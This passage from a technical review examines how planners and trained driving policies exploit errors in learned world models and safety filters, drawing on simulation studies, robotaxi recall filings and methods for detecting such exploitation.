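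To correct the bias, Yan and colleagues made synthetic crashes by altering recorded scenes. They steered the car toward the edge of the road, a solid object or another road user, then recalculated what the space around the car would contain. These clips made up 20% of the training samples. The table shows DiffusionDrive's NAVSIM scores after training against each version of the world model.

| World model used in training | NAVSIM score |
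| --- | --- |
| None (original policy) | 88.1 |
| Optimistic model | 85.3 |
| Model trained partly on synthetic crashes | 89.1 |
| Same, with changes that hold the predicted car to its path | 89.3 |
| Same, with a more detailed reward | 89.8 |

NAVSIM computes its scores without the world model, so the model's errors could not affect them. Optimizing the policy against the optimistic model made it score worse than it did without such training. This is harm from search, and the best evidence among these studies that optimization exploited a world model's errors. It doesn't establish divergence, because Yan and colleagues don't report how the predicted reward changed for the harmed policy. They also give no collision rate for it, so the lower score could reflect less progress or more time off the road rather than more collisions.

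Two further results suggest that optimism may not explain the whole loss. According to the supplement to *AD-R1* (2026), raising the share of synthetic crashes from 20% to 50% made the world model slightly better at predicting danger, but the policy trained against it scored only 87.4. The supplement attributes this to simplified physics in the synthetic clips, which made the model's general predictions less accurate. When Yan and colleagues switched off the safety penalties in another test, the policy scored 88.5. A world model that never predicts danger should have about the same effect as removing the penalties, so some other error probably helped lower the score to 85.3. The comparison is imperfect because the test without penalties used the corrected model and the more detailed reward.

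It is also unclear which optimistic model made the result worse. The main paper names I²-World, but the supplement lists the 85.3 next to accuracy figures that the main paper gives for a different model, DOME.

The corrected model reduced the policy's collision rate only slightly, from 1.8% to 1.6%. The policy's score for staying on the road rose from 96.2 to 97.5, and its progress score rose from 82.2 to 84.8.

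Another approach is to keep training away from paths the world model predicts badly. *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that world models trained on near-expert driving hallucinate when given paths far from that driving. Its policy was therefore trained on up to 256 paths per scene that ended within 10 meters lengthwise, 5 meters sideways and 20 degrees of heading of the human driver's path. The paper doesn't measure how much harm more distant paths would have done, so it doesn't show that a policy would have exploited the model's errors.

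Staying close to a human's path doesn't make a path safe, either. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about 16,000 stored paths for dangerous ones close to the human's. For 85.8% of their training samples, they found at least one path that averaged 0.3 to 1 meter from the human's but scored zero on the benchmark. DreamerAD's limits allow many such paths, but it has some protection against them because its reward model learned from a simulator's scores for both good and bad paths within those limits.

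### A world model that learned from mistakes

A world model can avoid survivorship bias if its training data include the results of bad decisions. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) describes Jev-AD, a driving system built around such a model. Every half second, the car chooses one of up to five actions: change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. The world model, a small language model, reads a text description of the nearby vehicles and predicts how they would move over the next two seconds after each action. Ordinary code checks these predictions for collisions and close calls. A second model, Jev, then picks the action that looks safe and best fits the passenger's request.

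Qu and colleagues produced training data by simulating the outcome of every available action at each decision, including actions that ended in a crash. In about half of the training episodes, they also forced the car to take a few arbitrary actions so that the data would contain mistakes and recoveries.

They compared the world model with a simple rule that assumes every nearby vehicle keeps its speed and heading. The traffic came from recordings of two California freeways, and other vehicles could react when the car got in their way. The first three rows below cover 19,383 candidate actions, and the last two come from 500 episodes in which Jev drove.

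| Measure | World model | Constant velocity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous actions caught | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| Collisions caught | 91.3% | 95.1% |
| False alarms on safe actions | 10.0% | 17.0% |
| Episodes with a collision | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Average time to stop when asked | 1.8 s | 3.4 s |

With only a text description of the scene and no predictions, Jev collided in 48.2% of episodes, so either kind of prediction prevented most crashes. Jev had 14 collisions with the world model and 9 with the other kind of prediction. That difference could easily be chance, and the order was reversed in simulated highway merging (2.4% against 2.8%). If the difference is real, it could be because the world model caught a smaller share of collisions. The world model's main advantage was fewer false alarms. It predicted that the driver behind would brake too, so the car could stop sooner.

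Qu and colleagues also measured errors in the states their car reached. The world model missed 7.9% of dangerous actions there, compared with 7.3% on held-out data. The constant-velocity rule, which has no learned errors to exploit, showed a similar increase, from 7.7% to 8.5%, so the states the car reached were probably a little harder to predict. These figures cover every available action, so they don't give the error rate for the actions the car chose. They show no sign that planning steered the car toward the model's errors, and five options per decision gave it few chances to exploit them. In 8 of the 12 collisions in the merging tests, the car was trapped near the end of a ramp after the world model had, for several steps, flagged every option as dangerous.

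### How a latent safety filter works

Some robots use a world model to veto actions that another program has chosen. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe the standard design. An encoder compresses camera images into a latent state *z*, and the world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on labeled failures returns a margin *ℓ(z)*, which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. A value function then looks further ahead. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, it satisfies

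*V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }*

The minimum gives the worst moment along the way, and the maximum corresponds to the robot's best attempt to escape. A negative value means the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a fallback action, which is the one expected to lead to the highest value.

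Suppose a robot has a current margin of 0.6 and three available actions, which lead to states with true values of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2. The value of its current state is −0.2, so the filter should have stopped it from getting there. If the world model wrongly predicts that one action leads to a state with a value of 0.8, the current state's value becomes 0.6. The filter then treats the current state as safe, even though every action eventually leads to failure, and the fallback policy will pick the mispredicted action. As with cost critics, taking the best estimate over all actions favors such errors, and training spreads them to earlier states.

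Seo and colleagues illustrate such an error with a simulated car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data contained no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicted the outcome of actions that would take the car inside, the next predicted image showed the car somewhere safe, as if it had jumped there. A filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive into the rectangle. The example shows how the error arises, but it doesn't measure how often a filter's own search leads to it.

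### Counting uncertainty as failure

The remedy in this study, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. Seo and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state and measured their disagreement *u*, using a formula that separates lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness. They then replaced the margin with

*min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }*

where *κ* is a positive constant. The new margin is negative whenever the disagreement exceeds the limit *ε*, even if the predicted state looks safe. They set *ε* using held-out recordings so that few familiar transitions would exceed it. The value function learns from this new margin, so the filter can steer the robot away before it reaches unfamiliar territory.

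The disagreement has to be measured for the action as well as the state, because the simulated car jumps to a safe place that looks familiar. Seo and colleagues tested this with training data that contained no failures. A filter that measured familiarity from the predicted state alone detected 56% of unsafe states. A similar filter that also used the action detected 87%, and the ensemble detected 95%. But when they raised the limit, *ε*, by 0.3, the ensemble detected only 43%.

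In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The filters supervised a trained policy from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
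| With uncertainty term | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The uncertainty term removed a third of the failures that remained with the plain filter, but led to many more interventions. Two generally cautious methods, which lowered value estimates without measuring uncertainty, helped less, failing in 33% and 41% of runs. In a Jenga test with a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over, and the filter with the uncertainty term failed less often than the plain one.

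Seo and colleagues conclude that the plain filter overrated unfamiliar actions and so proposed unsafe ones, which would be exploitation by the fallback policy. Their measurements don't settle whether this happened. The world model's average error over a run was about the same with the plain filter (60.2) as with no filter (59.3), and was 43.1 with the uncertainty term. But the plain filter overrode only 7% of actions, so an average over whole runs could hide large errors in those moments. The table therefore shows that the world model's errors weaken a filter, but not how far the filter's own search favored actions that the model misjudged.

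The models in an ensemble can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found that this happened when a simulated car crossed a slippery patch that was missing from the training data.

### States that the encoder merges

Uncertainty estimates can't help a latent safety filter if the encoder has discarded the information needed to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) argues that because a latent filter's decision depends only on the latent state and the action, the filter must treat two situations alike if the encoder gives them the same latent state. When an action is safe in one and causes a crash in the other, the filter is wrong about one of them, and neither a better classifier nor longer training of the filter can change that. Mootz and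 colleagues credit a 2025 study by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy with showing that latent filters do fail when the latent state lacks the information needed for safety.

A filter can still avoid the crash by blocking the action in both situations. To measure how many safe transitions this approach must block, Mootz and colleagues grouped recorded transitions with similar latent states and actions. If a group contains nine safe transitions and one crash, a filter that gives one answer per group has to block all ten to prevent the crash. They call the share of all safe transitions that are in such mixed groups the overlap, and proved that such a filter must block at least this share to catch every recorded crash.

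The experiment compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball toward a goal. A block stood in the maze, and only the camera images showed where. Each filter's threshold was set to miss about 2% of all dangerous actions.

| Encoder used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Dangers from the block missed | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The planner's world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
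| The same model, trained with safety labels as well | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder, trained on safety labels only | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of its goals but hit the block in 11% of episodes and a wall in 37%. With the separate encoder, it reached just as many goals, and the collision rates fell to 1% and 6%. The other two filters prevented nearly all contact with the walls, but mostly by stopping the ball before it had moved far.

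The overlap depends on how finely the transitions are grouped. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%, and the separate encoder still had by far the lowest overlap. The filters in the table also blocked far fewer safe actions than the overlap would lead one to expect, because they used trained classifiers that can give different answers within a group. The overlap is therefore better for comparing encoders than for predicting how many safe actions a filter will block.

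A more direct test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. With the planner's own encoder, the filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. The block was plainly visible in the images, but the encoder, trained only to support the planner's predictions, did not preserve it. With the separate encoder, the filter classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

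The first filter met its target across all dangers, but its overall miss rate of 2% hid a 15% miss rate for dangers caused by the block. An average over scenes can similarly hide a collision checker's failure on thin poles.

Mootz and colleagues' experiment shows that merged states cause errors and unnecessary caution, but it doesn't show a planner exploiting them. The planner chose each action without using the filter, so it never searched for actions that the filter would wrongly allow. Mootz and colleagues also set the thresholds on random actions, and they leave extending the guarantee to the actions a planner proposes for future work.

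## How often exploitation happens

The cases so far can't be combined into a single rate of exploitation, because some researchers counted failures per plan or per scene and others per episode or per meter of driving. When a policy is trained against a learned model, each training run produces one policy, and testing that policy on thousands of scenes doesn't show whether another run would give the same result.

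The table gives one number from each main case. Results marked "indirect" are consistent with exploitation but are not divergence, harm from search, a traced error or an assertion.

| Case | Reported number | Counted per | Evidence | Optimization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door task (Tian and colleagues) | Final plan failed on 64 of 122 problems solved earlier in the search | Planning problem | Divergence | Cross-entropy search, 300 sequences a round |
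| Crusher | 0.054 safety stops, against 0.027 with hand-set costs | Drive between waypoints | Indirect | Search for the cheapest route |
| Forest robot (Tremblay and colleagues) | 9 interventions | 700 m of driving | Traced error | Graph search that had to visit every reachable place |
| Doom agent (Ha and Schmidhuber) | No count of games in which the agent stopped the monsters firing | Not applicable | Assertion | Evolutionary search over 1,088 weights |
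| I-80 driving policy (Henaff and colleagues) | 0% success | Test run | Divergence | Policy training |
| Roundabouts (Filos and colleagues) | 3 of 50 successes with the highest score, 21 with the lowest | Test run | Indirect | Gradient search on one path |
| Arm placements (Danielczuk and colleagues) | 8 of 44 failed through collision errors | Placement | Traced error | 300 trajectories a second |
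| Arm with swept-region distances (Michaux and colleagues) | 0 collisions in 500 | Trial | None found | Optimizer adjusting seven numbers |
| HalfCheetah (Ma and colleagues) | 80 of about 100 over the cost limit | Training episode | Indirect | Cross-entropy search |
| Block-pulling arm (Seo and colleagues) | 30% failures, 20% with an uncertainty term | Starting position | Indirect | Trained fallback policy |
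| *DriveTTO* | 41 of 12,146 fell to a zero score | Scene | Harm from search | Staged search with two scorers |
| DiffusionDrive (Yan and colleagues) | Score fell from 88.1 to 85.3 | Trained policy | Harm from search | Policy training, 64 paths per scene |
| Vista, in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* | Missed 91 of 100 collisions | Recorded crash | Model error only | None |

Collision errors spoiled 18% of the arm's placements, while DriveTTO's search produced new zero scores in 0.3% of scenes (41 of 12,146). These rates aren't directly comparable, because a placement involves many plans and a driving scene tests a single four-second path. At the 0.3% rate, a car that plans twice a second would make a bad plan about every two and a half minutes. This can't be read as a crash rate, because real driving is mostly easier than the benchmark's filtered scenes and the next plan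 can often correct a bad one.

The strength of the optimization also varies, even within a study. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* used five rounds of 64 samples for planners that generate their own proposals, or 320 sampled paths per scene. For planners with a fixed vocabulary, it used 100 rounds of 64, or 6,400 paths per scene. A failure rate pooled over all its planners would combine searches that differ in size by a factor of 20.

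Many papers report only how the repaired system performs. Kew and colleagues, for example, didn't publish how many paths their planner had to fix.

### The ratio of selected to candidate error

The natural baseline for a selected error rate is the candidate error rate, the share of the planner's starting candidates that are false-safe. If the ratio of the selected rate to the candidate rate is 1, the planner chooses false-safe plans no more often than a random draw would. If the planner is exploiting errors, the ratio should rise with the amount of search.

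In the worked example, every colliding path is shorter than every safe one. One candidate in ten collides, and the checker misses 2% of those, so the candidate error rate is 0.2% regardless of the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Selected error rate, independent misses | Ratio | Selected error rate, all missed together or none | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2% | 10 | 2% | 10 |
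| 100 | 18% | 91 | 2% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 87% | 434 | 2% | 10 |

The two kinds of checker look the same with only ten candidates, but they differ as the search grows. A ratio measured at one search size is therefore weak evidence about a planner that will later run on a faster computer, where it can search more candidates.

Measuring at several amounts of search also separates the effect of ranking from the effect of filtering. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates collide, and the checker passes 99 of the 100 safe paths and 18 of the colliding ones. The candidate error rate is 1.8%, but a robot that picks at random from the 117 paths that passed will collide 15% of the time. Filtering alone therefore produces a ratio of about 8.5. This factor is roughly the same for 100 candidates as for 10,000, so any growth beyond it comes from ranking and search.

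Researchers would need to publish both rates and their ratio, because the ratio has a ceiling. If half the candidates are false-safe, the ratio can't exceed 2, even for a planner that crashes every time.

None of the studies in the table reports this ratio. Tremblay and colleagues labeled the candidate connections but didn't give the error rate among those the robot drove. *DriveTTO* compared two pool sizes, but it used the average score, which also counts lost progress.

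Calculating either rate requires a test that is hard to exploit. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined NAVSIM's original score, which gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They built 42 pairs of paths that differed in direction but were nearly equal on everything the score measures. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 meters against the direction of traffic, yet the scores within each pair differed by an average of only about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

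Zhu and colleagues found the same gap when they followed TOAD's search. As the search progressed, the path with the highest predicted score improved on the official score but complied less with the driving direction. The scorer had learned a score that ignores direction, so this was not a false-safe error. But researchers who used that score to identify dangerous plans would record an improvement while wrong-way driving increased. Optimization doesn't always have this effect. NoRD, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, improved both its score and its direction compliance.

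### What a clean record can rule out

Dangerous plans are rare in good systems, so most tests are too small to measure them. If a planner collides with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 in 3/*n* is rounded from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 100 clean trials, the bound is just under 3%, and a planner that collides in 2.9% of trials would still get through 100 trials without a collision about one time in nineteen. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single collision raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

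These bounds assume that failures are independent, but failures of a shared model are often correlated. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backward at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed in this way would move. Both cars ran the affected software, so the second encounter was closer to a repeat of the first than to an independent trial.

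Repeated runs in the same scene may not be independent. Suppose 100 trials without a collision consist of ten runs in each of ten scenes. If each scene either always causes a collision or never does, the 100 runs count as only ten trials, and the upper bound on the collision rate is 26%.

Estimating the ratio takes even more data because each problem yields only one chosen plan. The candidate error rate is fairly easy to estimate in a simulator, since a planner may generate hundreds of candidates per problem. If the candidate rate is known to be 0.2% and 8 of 1,000 chosen plans are false-safe, the ratio is 4, with a 95% range of about 1.7 to 7.9. If only 2 are false-safe, the ratio is 1, with a range of about 0.1 to 3.6, so the planner might be choosing errors three times as often as chance or less often than chance.

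### Publication bias

Selective publication probably makes unprotected planners look worse than they are and finished systems look better. Researchers who propose a remedy need a baseline that fails, so they have a reason to choose tasks on which the unprotected planner does badly and less reason to tune that planner. Huang and colleagues, for instance, gave Safe SLAC a much lower cost limit without changing the settings that determine how fast it responds to violations. Researchers who look for exploitation and don't find it also have less to write about, although Tian and colleagues published the six combinations of model, task and planner in which search did little harm.

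Engineers developing a planner have the opposite incentive. If an early version drives through walls, they add a penalty or shorten the search, and the paper describes the version that works. Tuning can hide the problem unintentionally. The TOAD team's default is five search rounds, which is also where iPad's validation score peaked. The team published the decline after that point, but a paper that gave only the main results would show search helping every planner.

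Comparisons across planners built by other teams reduce both biases, because the researchers didn't choose each planner for its failures or spend months repairing it. TOAD and DriveTTO come closest to such a comparison, but only for driving scorers.

### Recalls on public roads

Robotaxi recalls provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Companies file them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, on a form that has a field for the cause of the defect. In the towed-pickup, pole, barrier, bus, flood and work-zone recalls below, the companies left that field empty or entered "NR", for "not reported".

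**The utility pole.** On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car pulled over at low speed in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
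- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. If so, a low score for a utility pole is a false-safe error, and the crash is a traced error. It is not public whether a trained network produced the score. Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo uses AI models to predict the behavior of other road users, but this doesn't establish how Waymo scored poles in 2024.

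A blog commentary, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the pole's location looked on the map like a safe place to pull over. This makes exploitation plausible, because a car looking for somewhere to stop compares many positions and can choose one that wrongly appears empty over a safe one. But Waymo gives no costs for the other positions, so there is no evidence that the low score led the planner to choose the pole's location. The commentary also asks how the low score got through reviews, simulation and road tests. One possible answer is that the score did no harm until the other three conditions were also present.

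**Gates and chains.** Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. None of the collisions caused an injury. The report attributes them to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, but doesn't specify which applied to which collision or identify any faulty component as learned. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and the one over the pole, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

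A barrier often blocks the whole road. Every path toward the destination then goes through it, so failing to detect it is an ordinary error rather than exploitation. Exploitation would be more likely if the car had left an open route to take a shorter one through a chain it hadn't detected, but the filing doesn't describe the routes.

In March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a two-section articulated bus in San Francisco. As the bus pulled out ahead of the car, its rear section hid the front one. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software wrongly determined that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section with it. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. The recall covered 300 driving systems, and this was the only collision.

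The car was following traffic in its lane when it wrongly predicted the movement of the vehicle ahead. Nothing in the account suggests that the planner preferred this path because of the error, so this looks like an ordinary error rather than exploitation. Cruise doesn't disclose whether the predictor was a trained network, a hand-written rule or a mixture.

### Filings from 2026

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, comes closest to describing a planner that preferred a path with a wrongly favorable score. It lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, where cars didn't recognize ramp closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway,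 didn't recognize the construction zone, or both.

If a car enters a closed lane to avoid another hazard, its planner has compared two options and chosen the wrong one. A learned model might have made the closed lane look open, which would be a false-safe error on the chosen path. Engineers might equally have set a priority badly, which would be a fault in the objective. The filing is consistent with either cause, and the remedy addressed both by improving recognition and giving construction zones more priority. Waymo doesn't say whether either part was learned.

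In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads. The car detected the water correctly and the fault was in its response, which suggests that the recall did not stem from a false-safe error.

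Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled 105 vehicles after one drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene in June, according to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*. The article doesn't identify a learned component or an alternative path that the planner rejected.

In November, Waymo issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over police directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the number of vehicles as 4,488 and lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None caused a collision, but all came after the summer's software update, so the update had not eliminated the problem. The other recall followed a crash in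 which the car moved off after passing traffic hid the officer who had stopped it. As with the Cruise bus, the software mishandled something that had passed out of view, and nothing in either account suggests that a search over paths made the error more likely.

### Miles are the wrong denominator

Waymo told reporters in May that its cars safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day", according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). At that pace, the 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 come to about one per 29,000 zones. But the 10,000 figure isn't limited to freeways, and if only one zone in a hundred was on a freeway, the freeway rate was about one in 290.

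No comparable rate can be calculated for the barrier collisions, because nobody publishes how many gates and chains the cars approached. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* gives only mileage. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and all 16 collisions happened before then, so they occurred more often than once per 6.25 million miles. The same rate per mile could mean that the software missed one gate in ten or one in ten thousand, depending on how often the cars encountered gates.

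The 3/*n* bound also applies to miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fault causes less than one collision per 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive 30 million miles without a collision from that fault, which would take 15 weeks at two million miles a week. A software release that changes the relevant behavior restarts the count.

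## Whether exploitation can be detected

Researchers can look for exploitation before a robot is deployed, while it is planning a motion, or after it has moved. Before deployment, they can run any number of bad plans in a simulator, but only in scenes they thought to include. During planning, the software has data from the real scene but can't yet observe the outcome. After the motion, the outcome is clear, but the robot may already have hit something.

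### Tests before deployment

Accuracy on held-out data measures how well a checker does on the motions in the test set, which usually come from random sampling or recordings. The planner can choose very different motions, which is why the accurate checker in the worked example still led to frequent collisions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose two plans have true costs of 5.0 and 5.4, and the model estimates 5.3 and 5.2. Neither estimate is off by more than 0.3, but the planner picks the worse plan.

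Good scores for a car's perception system don't guarantee safe plans either. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception errors that would make two driving planners fail in the CARLA simulator. Their program altered the list of nearby vehicles given to the planner. It first deleted one vehicle for a whole run to check whether this caused a crash, then shortened the deletion until the planner only just failed. It then tried small random changes, such as restoring a vehicle but shifting it slightly, and kept those that raised a standard detection score while still causing a failure.

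In one left turn, the planner failed even though the list omitted a vehicle only once in 390 detections and misplaced vehicles by an average of 6 cm. Most of the failures had detection scores above the 99th percentile of a real detector's scores on recorded scenes. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 samples without a collision rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash while the detection score stayed high, so random testing would seldom find these failures.

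A tester deliberately searched for these errors. A planner can't edit its own list of vehicles, so the experiment shows that harmful errors can occur despite good scores, but not that planners select for them. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2024) ran a similar stress test with more realistic errors. It trained a network to imitate the mistakes of real detectors, including phantom objects, then searched the network's plausible outputs for ones that endangered a learned planner. This raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85%.

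To test for exploitation itself, researchers have to execute the plans the planner chooses. Tian and colleagues propose routinely running the test they used on the door task, which counts the problems that the plan from an earlier iteration solves but the final plan fails. They suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first check. In the 61 door problems and 21 cube problems where they could compare the two plans, the failing one always had the lower predicted cost. The test requires a simulator, or a robot that can fail safely, and it doesn't measure exploitation in scenes outside the test set. It also leaves out problems that no iteration solves, which might include the model's worst errors.

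### Training on the failures

Researchers can add the failed plans and their real outcomes to the training data. This imitates the self-correction Henaff and colleagues described for robots that keep learning. But a retrained model has different errors, and the planner will search those too, so researchers have to repeat the test.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, used search to find gaps in the training data. Their program generated candidate action sequences, estimated how reliable the world model's prediction was for each, and executed the sequence with the lowest estimate. They collected 50 such runs for each of ten unfamiliar simulated tasks and retrained the model on them. A planner using the model then scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.276. Retraining on expert runs instead gave 0.362, and retraining on random actions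 gave 0.228. With only three test episodes per task, the smaller differences could be noise. *MEND* (2026) describes a detector that also logs suspicious predictions for retraining. Both methods collect errors that trigger a warning, so they can miss errors that a model makes with confidence, which a log of the planner's actual failures would include.

Failed plans sometimes reveal a fault in the data. Tian and colleagues found that the failed plans for the door task exploited position labels that disagreed with the camera images. The planner's success rate was 0.39 with the original model and 0.82 with one fine-tuned on corrected labels.

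### Warnings while the robot is planning

An exact collision check is the most reliable way to detect exploitation when the geometry is known, as it was for the arm plans that Kew and colleagues' planner repaired. The check doesn't use the learned model, so optimizing a plan against that model doesn't make the check less reliable, but it assumes that the geometry is complete.

Using ensemble disagreement to detect exploitation doesn't require exact geometry. This method relies on separately trained networks agreeing where they are right and making different mistakes where data are scarce. But networks trained on the same data can share an error. Penalizing disagreement might make the planner favor shared errors, because the penalty removes competing options on which the networks disagree.

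In the worked example, suppose a second checker also misses 2% of colliding paths, and the planner accepts only paths that both checkers pass. If their misses are independent, both miss a given colliding path 0.04% of the time, and the planner's collision rate falls from 87% to 4%. If the second checker misses half of the paths that the first one misses, the collision rate falls only to 63%.

A world model can be wrong even when its ensemble shows little disagreement. When Cao and Bansal's simulated car crossed the slippery patch, it moved 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted, but the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the warning threshold until the car crashed. However, this error arose because the environment changed, not because a planner exploited the model.

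In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement among an ensemble of networks can miss errors in longer predictions. They trained world models on four simulated movement tasks, along with ensembles of five networks that each predicted the next latent state. In 50-step predictions from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The world model had drifted back to familiar states that the robot would not actually have reached. The networks agreed about what follows from those states, so their disagreement no longer reflected the accumulated error. The model also overestimated rewards in these predictions, which could lead a policy trained inside it to favor them.

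Supporters of ensembles can reply that a warning doesn't have to catch every error to be useful. The uncertainty penalty of 2019 turned a policy that always failed into one that succeeded in most runs, and requiring two scorers to agree prevented most of the harm from a larger pool of paths. Hansen and Wang found that three warning signals, including how much predictions varied between random seeds, each had a correlation of about 0.80 with the quality of a world model's predictions. But they calculated these correlations on 9,000 held-out sequences, which no planner had optimized to look good.

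Novelty detection assumes that a model's errors occur on inputs unlike its training data. That assumption is weakest when the detector is applied to the predicted outcome, because the planner has optimized that outcome to resemble success. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that the cross-entropy method had solved at some point in its search. The table shows how often each score ranks a failed plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

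| Warning score | Door task | Cube task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of these would be useful for detecting exploitation. For all but one of the failed plans in the door task, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

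Tian and colleagues then compared each plan's actions with its predicted outcome. Their world models predict one state for every five actions. They trained a small network to estimate the sum of those five actions from two consecutive states. It estimates the sum because many sequences with the same sum lead to the same state. The planner penalizes a plan whose actions don't add up to that estimate, because the plan is then inconsistent with its prediction.

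This "round-trip check" raised the success rate on the door task from 0.39 to 0.76, and from 0.56 to 0.94 for MPPI with a different world model. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time. The check only has to make bad candidates rank lower on average, which is easier than classifying each plan as safe or unsafe. It is also a learned model that the planner optimizes against, so a longer search might find plans that exploit errors in both networks. In these tests, however, the gain lasted through all 30 iterations.

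### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction converts a model's past errors into a safety margin with a known failure rate. For a network that predicts an arm's clearance, it could work like this:

1. Engineers choose 99 random motions that the network did not train on.
2. They give each motion a score, which is the number of centimeters by which the network overestimated the clearance.
3. They sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the margin.
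4. The planner subtracts this margin from every later prediction.

If a new motion comes from the same random process as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is within the margin at least 90% of the time. For *N* calibration cases and an allowed failure rate *ε*, the margin is the score in place (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), with the place rounded up. The guarantee holds however bad the network is, because a bad network gets a large margin.

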